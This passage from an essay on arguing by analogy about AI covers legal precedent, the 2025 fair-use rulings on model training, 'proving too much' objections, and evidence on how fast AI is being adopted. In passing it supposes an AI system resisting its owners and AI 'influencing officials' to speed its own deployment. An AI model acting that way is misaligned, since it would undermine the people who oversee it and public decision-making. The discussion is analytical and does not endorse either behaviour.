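| p1, p2, d1, d2 | Either side may win | Either side may win |

Four factors, each present or absent, make 16 possible cases. Under the reason model the precedent controls the 4 that have p1 and lack d2. Under the result model it controls only the 2 that also have p2.

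For *Donoghue*, let p1 be that a careless manufacturer left a defect in a product, p2 that the customer swallowed it, and d1 that the customer had no contract with the manufacturer. Dr Grant's case lacks p2. If the Lords' reason was p1, the reason model requires a decision in his favour, while the result model leaves his case open. *Farr* adds d2, the chance to inspect, so the court was free to distinguish. (Lord Atkin wrote the lack of such a chance into his ruling, but for this purpose we can count the chance itself as a factor for the defendant.)

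The model doesn't determine whether d2 really outweighs p1. It also takes the factors and the reason as given, so Stone's problem arises again when someone writes them down. If the Lords' reason had been that a careless manufacturer left a defect in something to eat or drink, both models would have left Dr Grant's case open.

### Training AI and teaching children

In June 2025 two American judges disagreed about a comparison between AI and people. Authors had sued AI companies for training language models on their books without permission, and the companies replied that this was fair use, an exception that allows some copying. Judges weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair. The first is the purpose and character of the use, and the fourth is its effect on the market for the copied work.

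In *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided that Anthropic's training of its models was fair use, but that its permanent library of pirated books was not. The authors who sued had compared training a model to training a person to read and write, and argued that they should be able to forbid it. Alsup drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison, because everyone reads books and then writes new things, and it would be unthinkable to make people pay each time they drew on what they had read. The authors also complained that the models would produce an explosion of competing works. Alsup assumed that this was true, but thought that they could make the same complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well, and that the Copyright Act doesn't protect authors from that kind of competition.

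Two days later, in the same court's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria called the comparison with teaching children to write an "inapt analogy". He was free to reject it because one district judge's ruling doesn't bind another. He reasoned that a language model, unlike teaching children to write, lets a single person produce countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the time and creativity they would otherwise take.

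Chhabria then tied this to the purpose of copyright, which is to preserve people's incentive to create. They lose some of that incentive if copying ruins the market for their work. A romance novel written by a model can take a sale from one written by a person, even if the model's novel copies nothing. He called this effect market dilution. A model can produce millions of rival works, but courts had paid little attention to the effect because earlier cases usually compared one original with one later work, and a single rival does little damage.

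The two judges hardly disagree about the facts, since Alsup had already assumed that there would be an explosion of competing works. They disagree about whether copyright law protects against competition from works that don't copy anything. If it does, the amount of competition is crucial; otherwise the amount is irrelevant, and the objection to Alsup's comparison fails. Repeating that AI is much faster than a child won't settle that legal question.

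Chhabria's treatment of a similar comparison shows that whether a factual difference counts depends on the legal question. Law professors who supported the authors had argued that training a model on a book has the same purpose as a person reading one. He answered that a model learns statistical patterns by predicting missing words billions or trillions of times, and that Meta, the defendant in his case, had built a tool that anyone can use to create new works. These differences favoured Meta on the first factor, where the question was the purpose of the copying, but the tool's power to multiply writing also threatened to hurt Meta when the question was the market. Under the second factor, the nature of the copied work, how the model learns made no difference, because the patterns it learns still come from the authors' creative choices.

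He also distinguished a precedent that Meta relied on, in which a court had allowed Google to copy books into a searchable database. Google's search tool would have worked equally well on books full of gibberish, but Meta's models needed good writing. This difference was directly relevant to Meta's argument, because Meta had claimed that it used only the non-expressive parts of the books.

The thirteen authors who sued Meta had a relevant difference and a reason it mattered, but that was not enough to win. They barely mentioned market dilution and gave no evidence that Meta's models could write books that competed with theirs, that such books would reduce their sales, or that the damage would be smaller if Meta had trained without copyrighted books. Meta's expert found no effect on sales after the release of one of its models. Although Meta had the burden of proving fair use, Chhabria decided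 for Meta on the training claim because the authors had answered its evidence with speculation.

The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* criticizes Alsup's comparison less carefully. The Alliance is an organization of creators that supported the authors in the Meta case. The article begins with the "myriad ways" in which AI differs from human experience, but the number of differences doesn't show that any of them is relevant. It then names speed and scale, as Chhabria did, and adds that AI can memorize and reproduce the works it trained on. That would be relevant too, but the authors in Alsup's case did not claim that any infringing text had reached users, and in Chhabria's case neither side's expert could get Meta's model to produce more than 50 words from any of the authors' books.

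### Precedents that bind and precedents that only inform

Courts follow precedents partly for reasons that don't apply to forecasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of authority. A decision has theoretical authority if the circumstances in which the court made it are a good reason to believe it is correct. It has practical authority if it helps to make the law, so later courts have to follow it even when they think it was wrong. Common law precedents have practical authority. The nuclear agreements are at most evidence about how rivals behave, and don't oblige the United States and China to behave the same way.

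A forecaster can give a precedent little weight without finding a relevant factual difference between it and AI. For example, perhaps the superpowers reached their agreements partly by luck, and would have failed with a few different officials. A lower court, however, can't refuse to follow the House of Lords on the ground that the Lords might easily have decided the other way. Fairness also gives courts a reason to be consistent, because two people in the same legal position have a claim to the same treatment. A forecaster who predicts a treaty on nuclear weapons but not on AI isn't treating anyone unfairly, though they should be able to explain the difference.

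A new factor also has a different effect in court than in a forecast about AI. When d2 appears in Horty's model, the judge may decide either way, and the decision becomes part of the law. But a critic who points out that AI is hard to inspect can't simply choose to conclude that there will be no agreement. Whether the difficulty of inspection outweighs a shared danger is a question of fact, which the critic can get wrong.

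The most important difference between a legal precedent and a historical one is that nobody writes a ratio, the official reason for the decision, for a historical event. The United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements even though they distrusted each other. Both would have lost from a disaster, and people had seen what the disaster looked like. If a court had produced that outcome, it could have announced that the shared loss was its reason, and it would then have been unnecessary for people to have seen the disaster. Diplomats and historians have given reasons for the agreements, but none of them has the authority to settle which were essential. Without further evidence, we know only the result, so the result model is the safer guide. Under that model, the precedent doesn't cover AI, because nobody has seen an AI takeover.

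To reach the stronger conclusion that the reason model allows, Hinton's defenders would need evidence that the shared danger was enough to produce an agreement without Hiroshima. They might find it in the negotiation records, or in other cases where rivals agreed to prevent a disaster that nobody had yet seen. They would still have to address inspection separately, because under both models a new factor against an agreement leaves the outcome open.

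## Checking whether an objection proves too much

An objection proves too much if its general principle would also have ruled out inferences that turned out to be sound. People who object that AI is different rarely state a principle, but their objection depends on one, just as a judge who distinguishes a precedent makes a rule that applies to later cases. If being software is enough to defeat one comparison, it should defeat every comparison between software and something else. Engineers and scientists have made many such comparisons, and in some cases we now know whether they were right, so we can check the objection against those.

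The test has four steps:

1. State the difference between the precedent and AI.
2. Write down the general principle that the objection needs.
3. Find another precedent and target that differ in the same way.
4. Check whether the inference from one to the other held.

Omar, for example, has doubts about an AI agreement because AI is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. If he thinks this difference rules out an agreement, he must assume that rivals never agree to give up a weapon unless they can inspect each other. That assumption is false, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it has no system of inspection.

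The Soviet Union then ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years, so Omar can try a better principle, that without inspection at least one side is likely to cheat. He now has to admit that the United States and China could sign an agreement, and his objection becomes that it might not work.

### Gaunilo's island

The best-known early use of the test, more than 900 years ago, was against an argument by the monk Anselm. Anselm defined God as the greatest being anyone can conceive. He held that existing is greater than not existing, so a God who didn't exist would not be the greatest conceivable being. He concluded that God exists.

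Another monk, Gaunilo, replied in 1078 with *An Answer to Anselm*, which describes a lost island that has more riches and delicacies than any other. If Anselm's reasoning works, the greatest conceivable island must exist too, since otherwise it would not be the greatest. Nobody believes this, so something must be wrong with the reasoning.

Gaunilo could make this reply without finding Anselm's mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* cites Bertrand Russell's remark that it is much easier to be convinced that such arguments are no good than to say exactly what is wrong with them.

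Mizrahi, in *On Proving Too Much*, found that most writing about this kind of reply dates from the nineteenth century. An 1879 textbook quotes the saying "he that proves too much, proves nothing." Alexander (2013), in *Proving Too Much*, popularized the idea among people who discuss AI risk. His example is the claim that you can't be an atheist because nobody can disprove the existence of God, but by the same reasoning you couldn't disbelieve in Bigfoot either.

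### What a parallel argument refutes

Juthe's *Refutation by Parallel Argument* (2008) explains how such replies work. The critic constructs a second argument whose parts correspond to those of the first. If the second argument clearly gives no good reason for its conclusion, neither does the first. The refutation is stronger the more clearly the two arguments are parallel, the second argument's premises are true, and its conclusion is false.

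The method also works on arguments that don't claim to be strict proofs. *Logical Analogies* (Govier 1985) discusses the writer Norman Podhoretz's argument that marijuana leads to heroin in a substantial number of cases because almost all heroin addicts began with marijuana. The philosopher Heidelberger replied that almost all heroin addicts also began by drinking water, so by the same reasoning water must be a dangerous drug.

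Heidelberger's reply is a good objection to the argument, but it's no evidence that marijuana is harmless. Juthe stresses that a parallel argument refutes an argument, not the claim that argument was meant to support. The same goes for objections about AI. If an objection to the comparison with evolution proves too much, that objection fails, but the comparison may still be bad for some other reason.

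### "AI is designed"

Some people who doubt that AI is dangerous reject comparisons with human evolution because engineers design AI systems, while nobody designed humans. This difference defeats the comparison by itself only if we can learn nothing about designed things from things nobody designed.

Diseases and computer viruses differ in the same way. In a simple model of an epidemic, let i be the share of a population that is infected, β the rate at which an infected member infects others, and δ the rate at which infected members recover. Then

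di/dt = βi(1 − i) − δi.

When i is small, the right-hand side is close to (β − δ)i, so an outbreak grows if β is greater than δ and dies out if β is less than δ. In 1991, Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied models of this kind to computer viruses. They concluded that imperfect protection can prevent a widespread outbreak if it keeps the rate of infection below a threshold. For example, if an infected computer infects three others a month but its owner removes the virus after a week, it infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak shrinks.

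The inference from diseases to computer viruses held because the threshold depends on how fast infections spread and end, not on whether anyone designed the virus. The objector's principle is therefore false. A narrower principle might survive, for example that we can learn little from undesigned things about features that designers control. Computer viruses are not a counterexample to it, because someone who writes a virus doesn't control how many computers it reaches. They also don't show whether AI developers control their systems' goals.

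### "AI is only software"

Another objection is that AI can't be as dangerous as nuclear weapons because it is only software. Taken literally, this objection relies on the principle that software can't physically hurt anyone. But between 1985 and 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. Earlier models had mechanical safeguards against such overdoses, but the Therac-25 relied on its software, which contained errors.

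The objector can reply that the software did harm only because people had connected it to a radiation machine. This is true, so a more useful question is what people will connect AI systems to.

The Therac-25 doesn't show that AI could do as much harm as a nuclear war, and software has never killed millions of people. But an objector who treats this record as a reason for calm about the future is assuming that a technology which hasn't yet caused a disaster on some scale never will. That assumption would have been wrong about nuclear weapons in July 1945, when no single bomb had ever destroyed a city. However, physicists had a good explanation of how an atomic bomb would work before anyone dropped one, and people who think AI could kill millions need to explain how it would do so.

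### "AI will be smarter than us"

Objections from people who worry about AI can also prove too much. They may respond to the point that electricity and the Industrial Revolution turned out well by saying that AI will be smarter than us, so we can learn nothing about it from past technology. This assumes that we can't learn how something smarter than us will behave from anything less intelligent than people. But tigers are less intelligent than people, and natural selection has no intelligence at all, so the same assumption rules out Hinton's tiger cub and the comparison with human evolution, which many arguments for AI risk rely on.

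We can't carry out the fourth step of the test here, because nobody knows yet whether the comparisons with tigers and evolution are right. The reply only shows that someone who accepts them can't consistently use this principle against electricity. Juthe gives an example of another reply that depends on what the other person believes. Someone argues that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol. An opponent answers that driving without a seat belt should then be legal too, because it is no more dangerous than hang gliding. This answer doesn't work against someone who already opposes seat-belt laws.

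*The Cumulative Force of Analogies* (Botting, 2017) points out that a person can also become consistent by giving up the case they had accepted. *One Man's Modus Ponens* (Gwern) discusses this pattern, in which one person accepts a premise and therefore its conclusion, while another rejects the conclusion and therefore the premise. Someone who thinks superintelligent AI is unlike anything before it can therefore drop the comparison to tigers, but will then have to argue for the danger without any precedents. They can't give up the case of computer viruses in the same way, because we can check how viruses spread.

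A better solution is to find a principle that gives a reason for treating the precedents differently. For instance, tigers and people pursue goals, but electricity doesn't. If the question is whether an AI system might resist its owners, that difference is a good reason to learn more from tigers and people than from electricity. The principle doesn't mention intelligence, and it still allows comparisons with electricity on other questions, such as how quickly factories adopt a new technology. It would be unfair to keep the original principle and apply it only to other people's comparisons.

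### From mice to people

Schaumann was looking for a drug against spasms when he guessed, from the curved tails of his mice, that meperidine would relieve pain as morphine does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tests on rats, rabbits and dogs, and then on people, proved him right. His guess is a good case to use against anyone who thinks that a large number of differences defeats an inference.

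Mice and people differ in weight, lifespan, diet and many other ways. People don't have tails, so the sign that Schaumann noticed could never have appeared in a human patient. The two drugs also differ, since morphine comes from poppies and meperidine is synthetic. The inference still succeeded because none of these differences stopped meperidine from relieving pain in people.

The meperidine case refutes the principle that mice can't tell us anything about people, but it doesn't show that drugs that work in mice usually work in people. Many don't, which is one reason researchers then test them in other species and in human volunteers. Meperidine is also famous because it worked, and textbooks have less reason to mention any compounds that curled a mouse's tail but failed in later tests.

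### From "never" to "less often"

If an objector claims that a kind of inference never works and is shown to be wrong, they can still argue that it works less often than others. For example, they might accept that epidemic models work for computer viruses but maintain that inferences from undesigned things to designed ones fail more often than other inferences. Moving to this weaker claim is legitimate, and it is often the claim they should have made in the first place.

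A single successful case can't refute the new claim. Juthe makes a similar point about diagnosis. A doctor can be right to treat red spots and a fever as signs of measles even if one patient with both symptoms has a different illness. According to Mizrahi, people who say an argument proves too much can mean that it has a false premise, that its form is invalid, or merely that it is inconclusive. Against the new claim, a successful case shows at most that the objection is inconclusive.

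Suppose that inferences from one undesigned thing to another succeed 80 percent of the time, and inferences from undesigned things to designed ones succeed 40 percent of the time. The principle that the second kind of inference never succeeds would be false, but the difference would still matter because it would halve the chance that a comparison between evolution and AI is right.

Suppose a defender of the comparison doesn't know these rates, looks through ten past inferences from undesigned things to designed ones, and reports one that succeeded. The table gives the chance of finding at least one success if the ten inferences are independent.

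| True success rate | Chance of at least one success in ten |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0 percent |
| 10 percent | 65 percent |
| 40 percent | 99.4 percent |
| 80 percent | Over 99.99 percent |

The success rules out the first row but barely helps to choose between 40 and 80 percent, because the defender was almost certain to find one either way.

A case picked at random is better evidence. If the two rates seemed equally likely beforehand, one random success makes the probability of the higher rate 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4), or about 67 percent. Five successes in five random cases would raise it to about 97 percent. Botting argues that several parallel cases support a conclusion better than one, and this calculation shows why that can be true. The calculation is valid only if nobody chose the cases for their outcomes, so both sides need to collect failures as well as successes.

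Retreating from "never" to "less often" also weakens the objection. "Never" would be enough to dismiss a comparison without examining it, while "less often" only reduces the support the comparison gives. The objector should also have some evidence that the rate is lower.

### Challenging the parallel case

A parallel case is itself a comparison, so someone can object that its two cases differ too. Defenders of Anselm, for example, argue that Gaunilo's island differs from God because there can't be a greatest conceivable island, since anyone can imagine one with a few more riches. *Gaunilo’s Criticism (adapted from Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy)* (Piippo, 2014) quotes a passage that distinguishes properties that have a maximum from those that don't. No proper fraction can exceed 1, for example, but length and temperature have no upper limit. The difference between God and the island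 is relevant if every property that makes God great has a maximum. If even one of them doesn't, Anselm's argument fails for the same reason as the island argument.

This exchange made progress because Anselm's defenders gave a reason why the difference matters. If no such reason were required, the two sides could argue forever. Juthe notes that in a heated debate people can answer any parallel case with "that's not the same thing." He describes a Swedish newspaper editorial against a plan to monitor people's internet use. The editorial asked why readers who thought only criminals need privacy lock the door when they use the toilet. A supporter of the plan could reply that using the toilet is nothing like using the internet.

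Juthe advises treating the toilet as a counterexample to the general claim that people with nothing to hide shouldn't mind being watched. It then only has to be a case where someone has nothing to hide and reasonably minds being watched, even if it doesn't resemble the internet at all. The claim's supporter has to rewrite it and, in doing so, reveal which features they consider relevant.

This is why the second step of the test is to write the principle down. If someone objects that computer viruses don't learn and AI systems do, we can reply that the principle was about designed things, and computer viruses are designed. The objector can change the principle to say that undesigned things give us no information about designed systems that learn, but that is false too. Around 1960, the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel studied cells in the brains of cats that respond to edges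 at particular angles, and artificial neural networks that learn to recognize images often develop edge detectors as well, although nobody programs them in.

A third case can also reveal a difference that does matter. When two cases share certain features and an outcome, but a third has the features without the outcome, Govier recommends in *Two Unreceived Views about Reasoning and Argument* looking for something else about the third case that prevents the outcome. In 2001, the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani showed that the epidemic threshold can disappear in very large networks where a few computers have an enormous number of connections. The relevant difference was the shape of the network, which has nothing to do with whether anyone designed the virus.

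The objector can keep revising the principle, but each new version has to allow the known successes, much as a court's new rule has to preserve the result of the earlier case. The process ends when the objector gives up, when the principle names a feature that would break the link, or when the principle becomes so narrow that it covers only advanced AI. In the second case, the remaining disagreement is about whether AI has that feature. In the third, past cases can neither refute nor support the principle, so the objector has to defend it with a reason or an experiment.

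## Comparing past cases with and without the feature

A critic who says that a difference makes an outcome less likely can test the claim by comparing how past cases with and without the feature turned out. The critic then asks what else was different about those cases. This is the hardest question to answer, because past cases rarely differ in only one way.

### Mill's two methods

John Stuart Mill described the logic of such comparisons in *A System of Logic* (1843). His method of agreement compares several cases with the same outcome. If they have only one other circumstance in common, that circumstance is the cause or effect of the outcome. His method of difference compares a case where the outcome occurred with one where it didn't. If the only other difference is a circumstance present in the first case and absent in the second, that circumstance is the effect, the cause or an indispensable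 part of the cause.

Omar could use the method of difference to support his claim that rivals are likely to cheat if they can't inspect each other. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union cheated. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles that allowed inspections, and by the 1991 deadline they had destroyed the missiles they had promised to. But the two treaties differed in more than inspection. By 1987 the Soviet Union had a leader who wanted better relations with the West, and a missile is much harder to hide than a flask of bacteria. Omar can't tell from this pair alone which of these differences mattered.

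Mill thought that nobody could apply the method of difference to whole societies, because no two countries differ only in the policy under study. Historians and economists therefore use a looser version. They look for cases that are alike in most of the ways that might matter, then examine the remaining differences one at a time.

### Electricity, computers and AI

People have compared past cases in this way to try to settle whether AI will spread through the economy as slowly as electricity and computers did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it will. They distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products by people and firms. Methods can improve suddenly, but they have little effect on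 the economy until products and adoption catch up, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades.

Their best-known precedent comes from the economic historian Paul David (1990), who wrote that people in 1900 might have said electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The gains took nearly 40 years to appear after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners who switched to electricity gained little efficiency at first. They gained much more once they had redesigned their factories around the production line, which also meant changing how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

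This argument relies on the premise that a general-purpose technology raises productivity only after organizations have changed how they work, and that they change slowly. David used the dynamo to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. In a longer version, David (1989) conceded that his analogy would have "many limitations" if taken very literally.

Steam power is a third case. Steam required moving workers into factories, electricity required new production lines, and computers required firms to reshape their administration (IMF, 2025). The productivity gains came late each time, so by the method of agreement, the need to reorganize looks like the cause of the delay.

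But in all three cases, businesses also had to buy and install expensive machines, so we can't use the method of agreement to determine whether the machines or the reorganization caused the delay. This matters for AI because most firms already own the computers they need to use it. The factories David describes are better evidence because they had electric power both before and after their owners redesigned them, and the large gains came only after the redesign. This comparison is closer to the method of difference, although other things also changed in industry over those decades.

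### Why AI might spread faster

People who expect AI to spread faster point out that it is software, so a company can release it at once to anyone with a phone or a computer. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, adds two differences. The project argues that AI is so general, and in some ways so similar to a person, that it is "near-trivial to integrate" into people's work, much as a lawyer might consult a paralegal. It also expects AI to help remove the remaining obstacles, for example by helping to redesign factories or by influencing officials to cut red tape.

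The claims about access, integration and AI's help with its own deployment are separate, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

Some software has spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 applications in which organizations make decisions about people using statistical predictions, such as who might commit a crime or which child is at risk of maltreatment. Most of these applications still use decades-old statistical methods, even though newer methods are also software. Ease of access is therefore not enough for rapid adoption.

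Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason for the delay. For instance, the medical software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

The AI Futures Project replies that these were specialized tools that a hospital had to buy, install and train its staff to use. Doctors can use ChatGPT without any of this, and the project cites a study in which 76 percent of them used it for clinical decisions. This is a reasonable use of the method of difference, because both cases involve software used by the same profession, but only the specialized tools require a decision by the hospital.

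But the tools also differ in what doctors use them for. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, discuss an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, including those who used it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The gap between 76 and 12 percent is so large that the two surveys almost certainly measured different things. Doctors may have taken up AI quickly because it is general, or because much of what they do with it carries little risk.

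### Adoption by people

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming compared the spread of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, with that of earlier technologies. They dated each technology from its first mass-market product. According to NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), they surveyed over 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024, using methods modelled on the government's Current Population Survey.

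Bick, Blandin and Deming report in the latest version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026) that 45 percent of this age group used generative AI in late 2024, about two years after ChatGPT's release. The Harvard Gazette (2024) gives their comparison figures as 20 percent for the internet after two years and 20 percent for the personal computer (PC) after three, the earliest point they could measure.

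These figures are good evidence for the claim about access, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that the figures leave out price and hours of use. A PC was a large purchase, whereas people can try a chatbot for free on a device they already have. Someone who bought a PC in the 1980s may have used it for hours a day, while someone who asked a chatbot one question still counts as a user. In their later guide, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant release removed one obstacle and "probably made diffusion slightly faster".

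Use at work is a better test of whether AI is easy to integrate than use in general. In the latest version of their paper, Bick, Blandin and Deming report that 27 percent of employed people had used generative AI for work in the previous week, including 10 percent who used it every workday, and conclude that it spread faster at work than the PC did. In an earlier revision, they reported 23 percent and concluded only that it spread as fast. The result for work is therefore less secure than the result for use in general, which was already in the first version.

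Habits can also change quickly when a product changes. Narayanan and Kapoor note that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day. They present this as a sign of slow adoption, but they also write that use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches between models automatically. People had ignored the thinking models partly because they had to select them, and OpenAI removed that obstacle with a software update, an option that a factory owner in 1900 didn't have. The example supports the AI Futures Project's position on obstacles within a product, but a software update can't remove obstacles outside it, such as the need to reorganize a hospital.

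### Adoption by firms

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used in producing goods or services. By that measure, according to the Economic Innovation Group, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6 percent at the beginning of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025. When the bureau began asking about AI in any business function, including marketing and accounting, the share was 17.3 percent.

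The new wording of the question probably explains most of the 7.3-point jump, which could otherwise be mistaken for a near doubling of adoption in two months. Under the old wording, the share had grown by 5.4 percentage points in about 20 months, or 0.27 points a month, so two more months at that rate would have added only about half a point. Because of the new wording, Poleg marks a break in the series on his chart in *Firms using AI*.

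The figures since then are comparable with one another. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts the share of firms using AI at 17 to 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a more detailed study covering November 2025 to January 2026, found a share of 18 percent, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. The weighted figure is higher because large firms use AI more. A forecaster who cares about workers should prefer it, though it measures how many workers are employed by firms that use AI, not how many use AI themselves.

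Firms in that study expected adoption to reach 22 percent within six months. If another 4 percent of firms started using AI every six months, half of all firms would be using it after about four years. At least one such forecast has been accurate. At the start of 2025, around 9 percent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption at the end of June was in line with this. But in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, firms expect much slower change, with a net 4 percent moving from no AI to some AI over three years. The forecasts come from different questions, and a constant rate is a poor model of how technologies spread.

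Even the four-year estimate would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because they predict slow changes in how organizations work, and a firm counts as a user if it uses AI for a single task such as writing advertisements. The Census Bureau has started to collect evidence on organizational changes too, with added questions about 15 business functions and about changes in training, workflow and investment (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). If firms adopt AI quickly but rarely change their workflows, they will resemble the factories that installed electric motors and kept the old layout.

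### From use to output

In the revision that reported 23 percent at work, workers used generative AI during 1 to 5 percent of all work hours and estimated that it saved them 1.4 percent of all work hours. That is about 34 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers, including non-users. The estimate depends on workers' own judgement of how long a task would have taken without AI. It also doesn't show what they did with the saved time, and an employee who finishes a report early may not produce anything more.

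Narayanan and Kapoor cite an earlier estimate that AI assisted 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Each productivity figure is a quarter of the matching share of hours, so the estimate in effect assumes that people are 25 percent more productive in the hours they use AI. If that assumption is right, the effect on the whole economy is small mainly because people use AI for so few hours. The IMF similarly says that steam had little effect on overall productivity at first because the industries using it were too small.

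In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, matches a different kind of measure to each stage between a new AI method and its economic effects. The same approach works for the claims about why AI is different:

| Measure | Result | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45 percent in late 2024 | Access: people can start quickly because AI is software |
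| Workers who use it every workday | 10 percent in late 2024 | Integration: AI fits easily into one person's work |
| Firms that use AI in any business function | 17 to 20 percent, December 2025 to May 2026 | Integration: AI fits easily into an organization's work |
| Time that workers think they save | 1.4 percent of work hours | Integration: AI brings gains before firms reorganize |

None of these measures tests whether AI can help deploy itself. Researchers could test this by comparing similar firms, some of which use AI to connect new software to their old systems and redesign their workflows, and some of which leave this work to people. If the firms using AI for this work put new products into regular use much sooner, the claim would have some support.

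The claim is also harder to believe for some uses than for others. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra summarizes two reasons why testing products in the real world takes time. Developers have to wait for the system to meet situations it can learn from, and people may not want to be test subjects while it still makes mistakes. Self-driving cars, for example, took more than two decades. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so an AI system that learned as efficiently as they do would need much less data. This answers the point about waiting for data, but passengers and regulators could still want years of safe driving first.

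### Predictions that both sides share

The surveys can't settle the whole dispute, because both sides expect AI to spread gradually for now. In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three members of the AI Futures Project published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives. By this they mean systems that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best people but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful.

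A gradual rise in adoption in 2026 is weak evidence against the AI Futures Project, because its members predicted it too. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) similarly criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor for inferring that AI is continuous with past technologies from the claim that its effects arrive gradually, when the effects may be gradual only at first. This is a fair warning about what early data can prove. But Narayanan and Kapoor also expect later effects to be slow because organizations will still need to change, and a critic has to explain why more capable AI would remove that need.

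Some of their claims are also much easier to test than others. In the guide, they restate their thesis as the view that a long chain of causes separates better AI from its effects on society, and admit that many readers find this almost tautological. Adoption figures couldn't refute it, because a long chain can still work quickly. The comparison with electricity supports a more testable claim, that large economic effects will take decades. It doesn't show that AI is safe. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* separates the argument about jobs, which depends on slow diffusion, from the argument about misuse.

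### Eight cases and the internet

Steam, electricity and computers are only three cases, so a researcher might want more. Suppose one finds eight technologies and sorts them by whether they arrived as software and whether businesses adopted them quickly. The numbers are invented:

| | Adopted quickly | Adopted slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived as software | 3 | 1 |
| Needed new equipment | 0 | 4 |

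Businesses quickly adopted three of the four software technologies and none of the four others. If software had no connection with speed, any three of the eight cases would be equally likely to be the quick ones. There are 56 ways to choose three cases from eight, and only 4 of them consist entirely of software. The chance of a pattern this strong would therefore be about 7 percent, which makes the researcher's result look fairly convincing.

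Suppose the internet is one of the three quick software cases. For a firm that already had computers and telephone lines, going online in the 1990s mostly meant adding software. But Narayanan and Kapoor recall that people often had to wait until they could afford a PC, so someone could reasonably say that the internet needed new equipment. Moving it to the equipment row leaves software with two quick cases out of three and equipment with one out of five. The chance of a pattern at least as favourable to software rises to 16 in 56, or about 29 percent.

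The researcher could also change the outcome instead of the feature. Many people started using the internet quickly, but if "adopted quickly" means that productivity rose quickly, the internet may belong in the right-hand column. Software then has two quick cases out of four and equipment still has none, a split that has a 21 percent chance of happening by luck. In both versions, one debatable decision makes the evidence much weaker without any new information about the other seven technologies.

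The researcher should define the feature and the outcome before looking at how each case turned out, and report the result under every reasonable classification. Otherwise they can easily count the internet as software or as equipment depending on which supports their conclusion.

More cases would help only if they were relevant to the link. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Instagram, Spotify or Netflix. Instagram was less useful before many people had joined, Spotify at first required an invitation, and Netflix charged for a subscription. ChatGPT had none of these handicaps, so its lead doesn't show that AI removes the usual obstacles. They add that Threads, a social media app, grew at least as fast at first and then disappointed. Adding dozens of apps like these to the table wouldn't help,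 because the comparison with electricity is about firms' need to reorganize, and firms didn't have to reorganize to use these apps.

Even eight well-chosen technologies might not show what caused the delay. If every technology that needed new equipment also needed new ways of working, the table would look the same whether the equipment or the reorganization caused the delay. The researcher therefore needs cases that involve one without much of the other. Television needed new equipment but hardly any reorganization at home, and it spread through American homes within about a decade. The software that Narayanan and Kapoor found in courts and hospitals needed little new equipment but required institutions to change, and the newer prediction software is still rare there. Both cases suggest that reorganization causes more delay than equipment, which favours Narayanan and Kapoor. However, television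 was adopted by households rather than institutions, and the stakes in courts and hospitals are unusually high, so these differences could also explain the contrast.

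## Testing a difference by experiment

Past technologies were hard to compare because those that needed new equipment usually needed new ways of working too. In an experiment, researchers can change one feature, keep the rest the same and see whether the outcome changes. If it does, the feature matters to that outcome. If the outcome stays the same in an experiment large enough to detect a change, the feature probably doesn't matter under those conditions.

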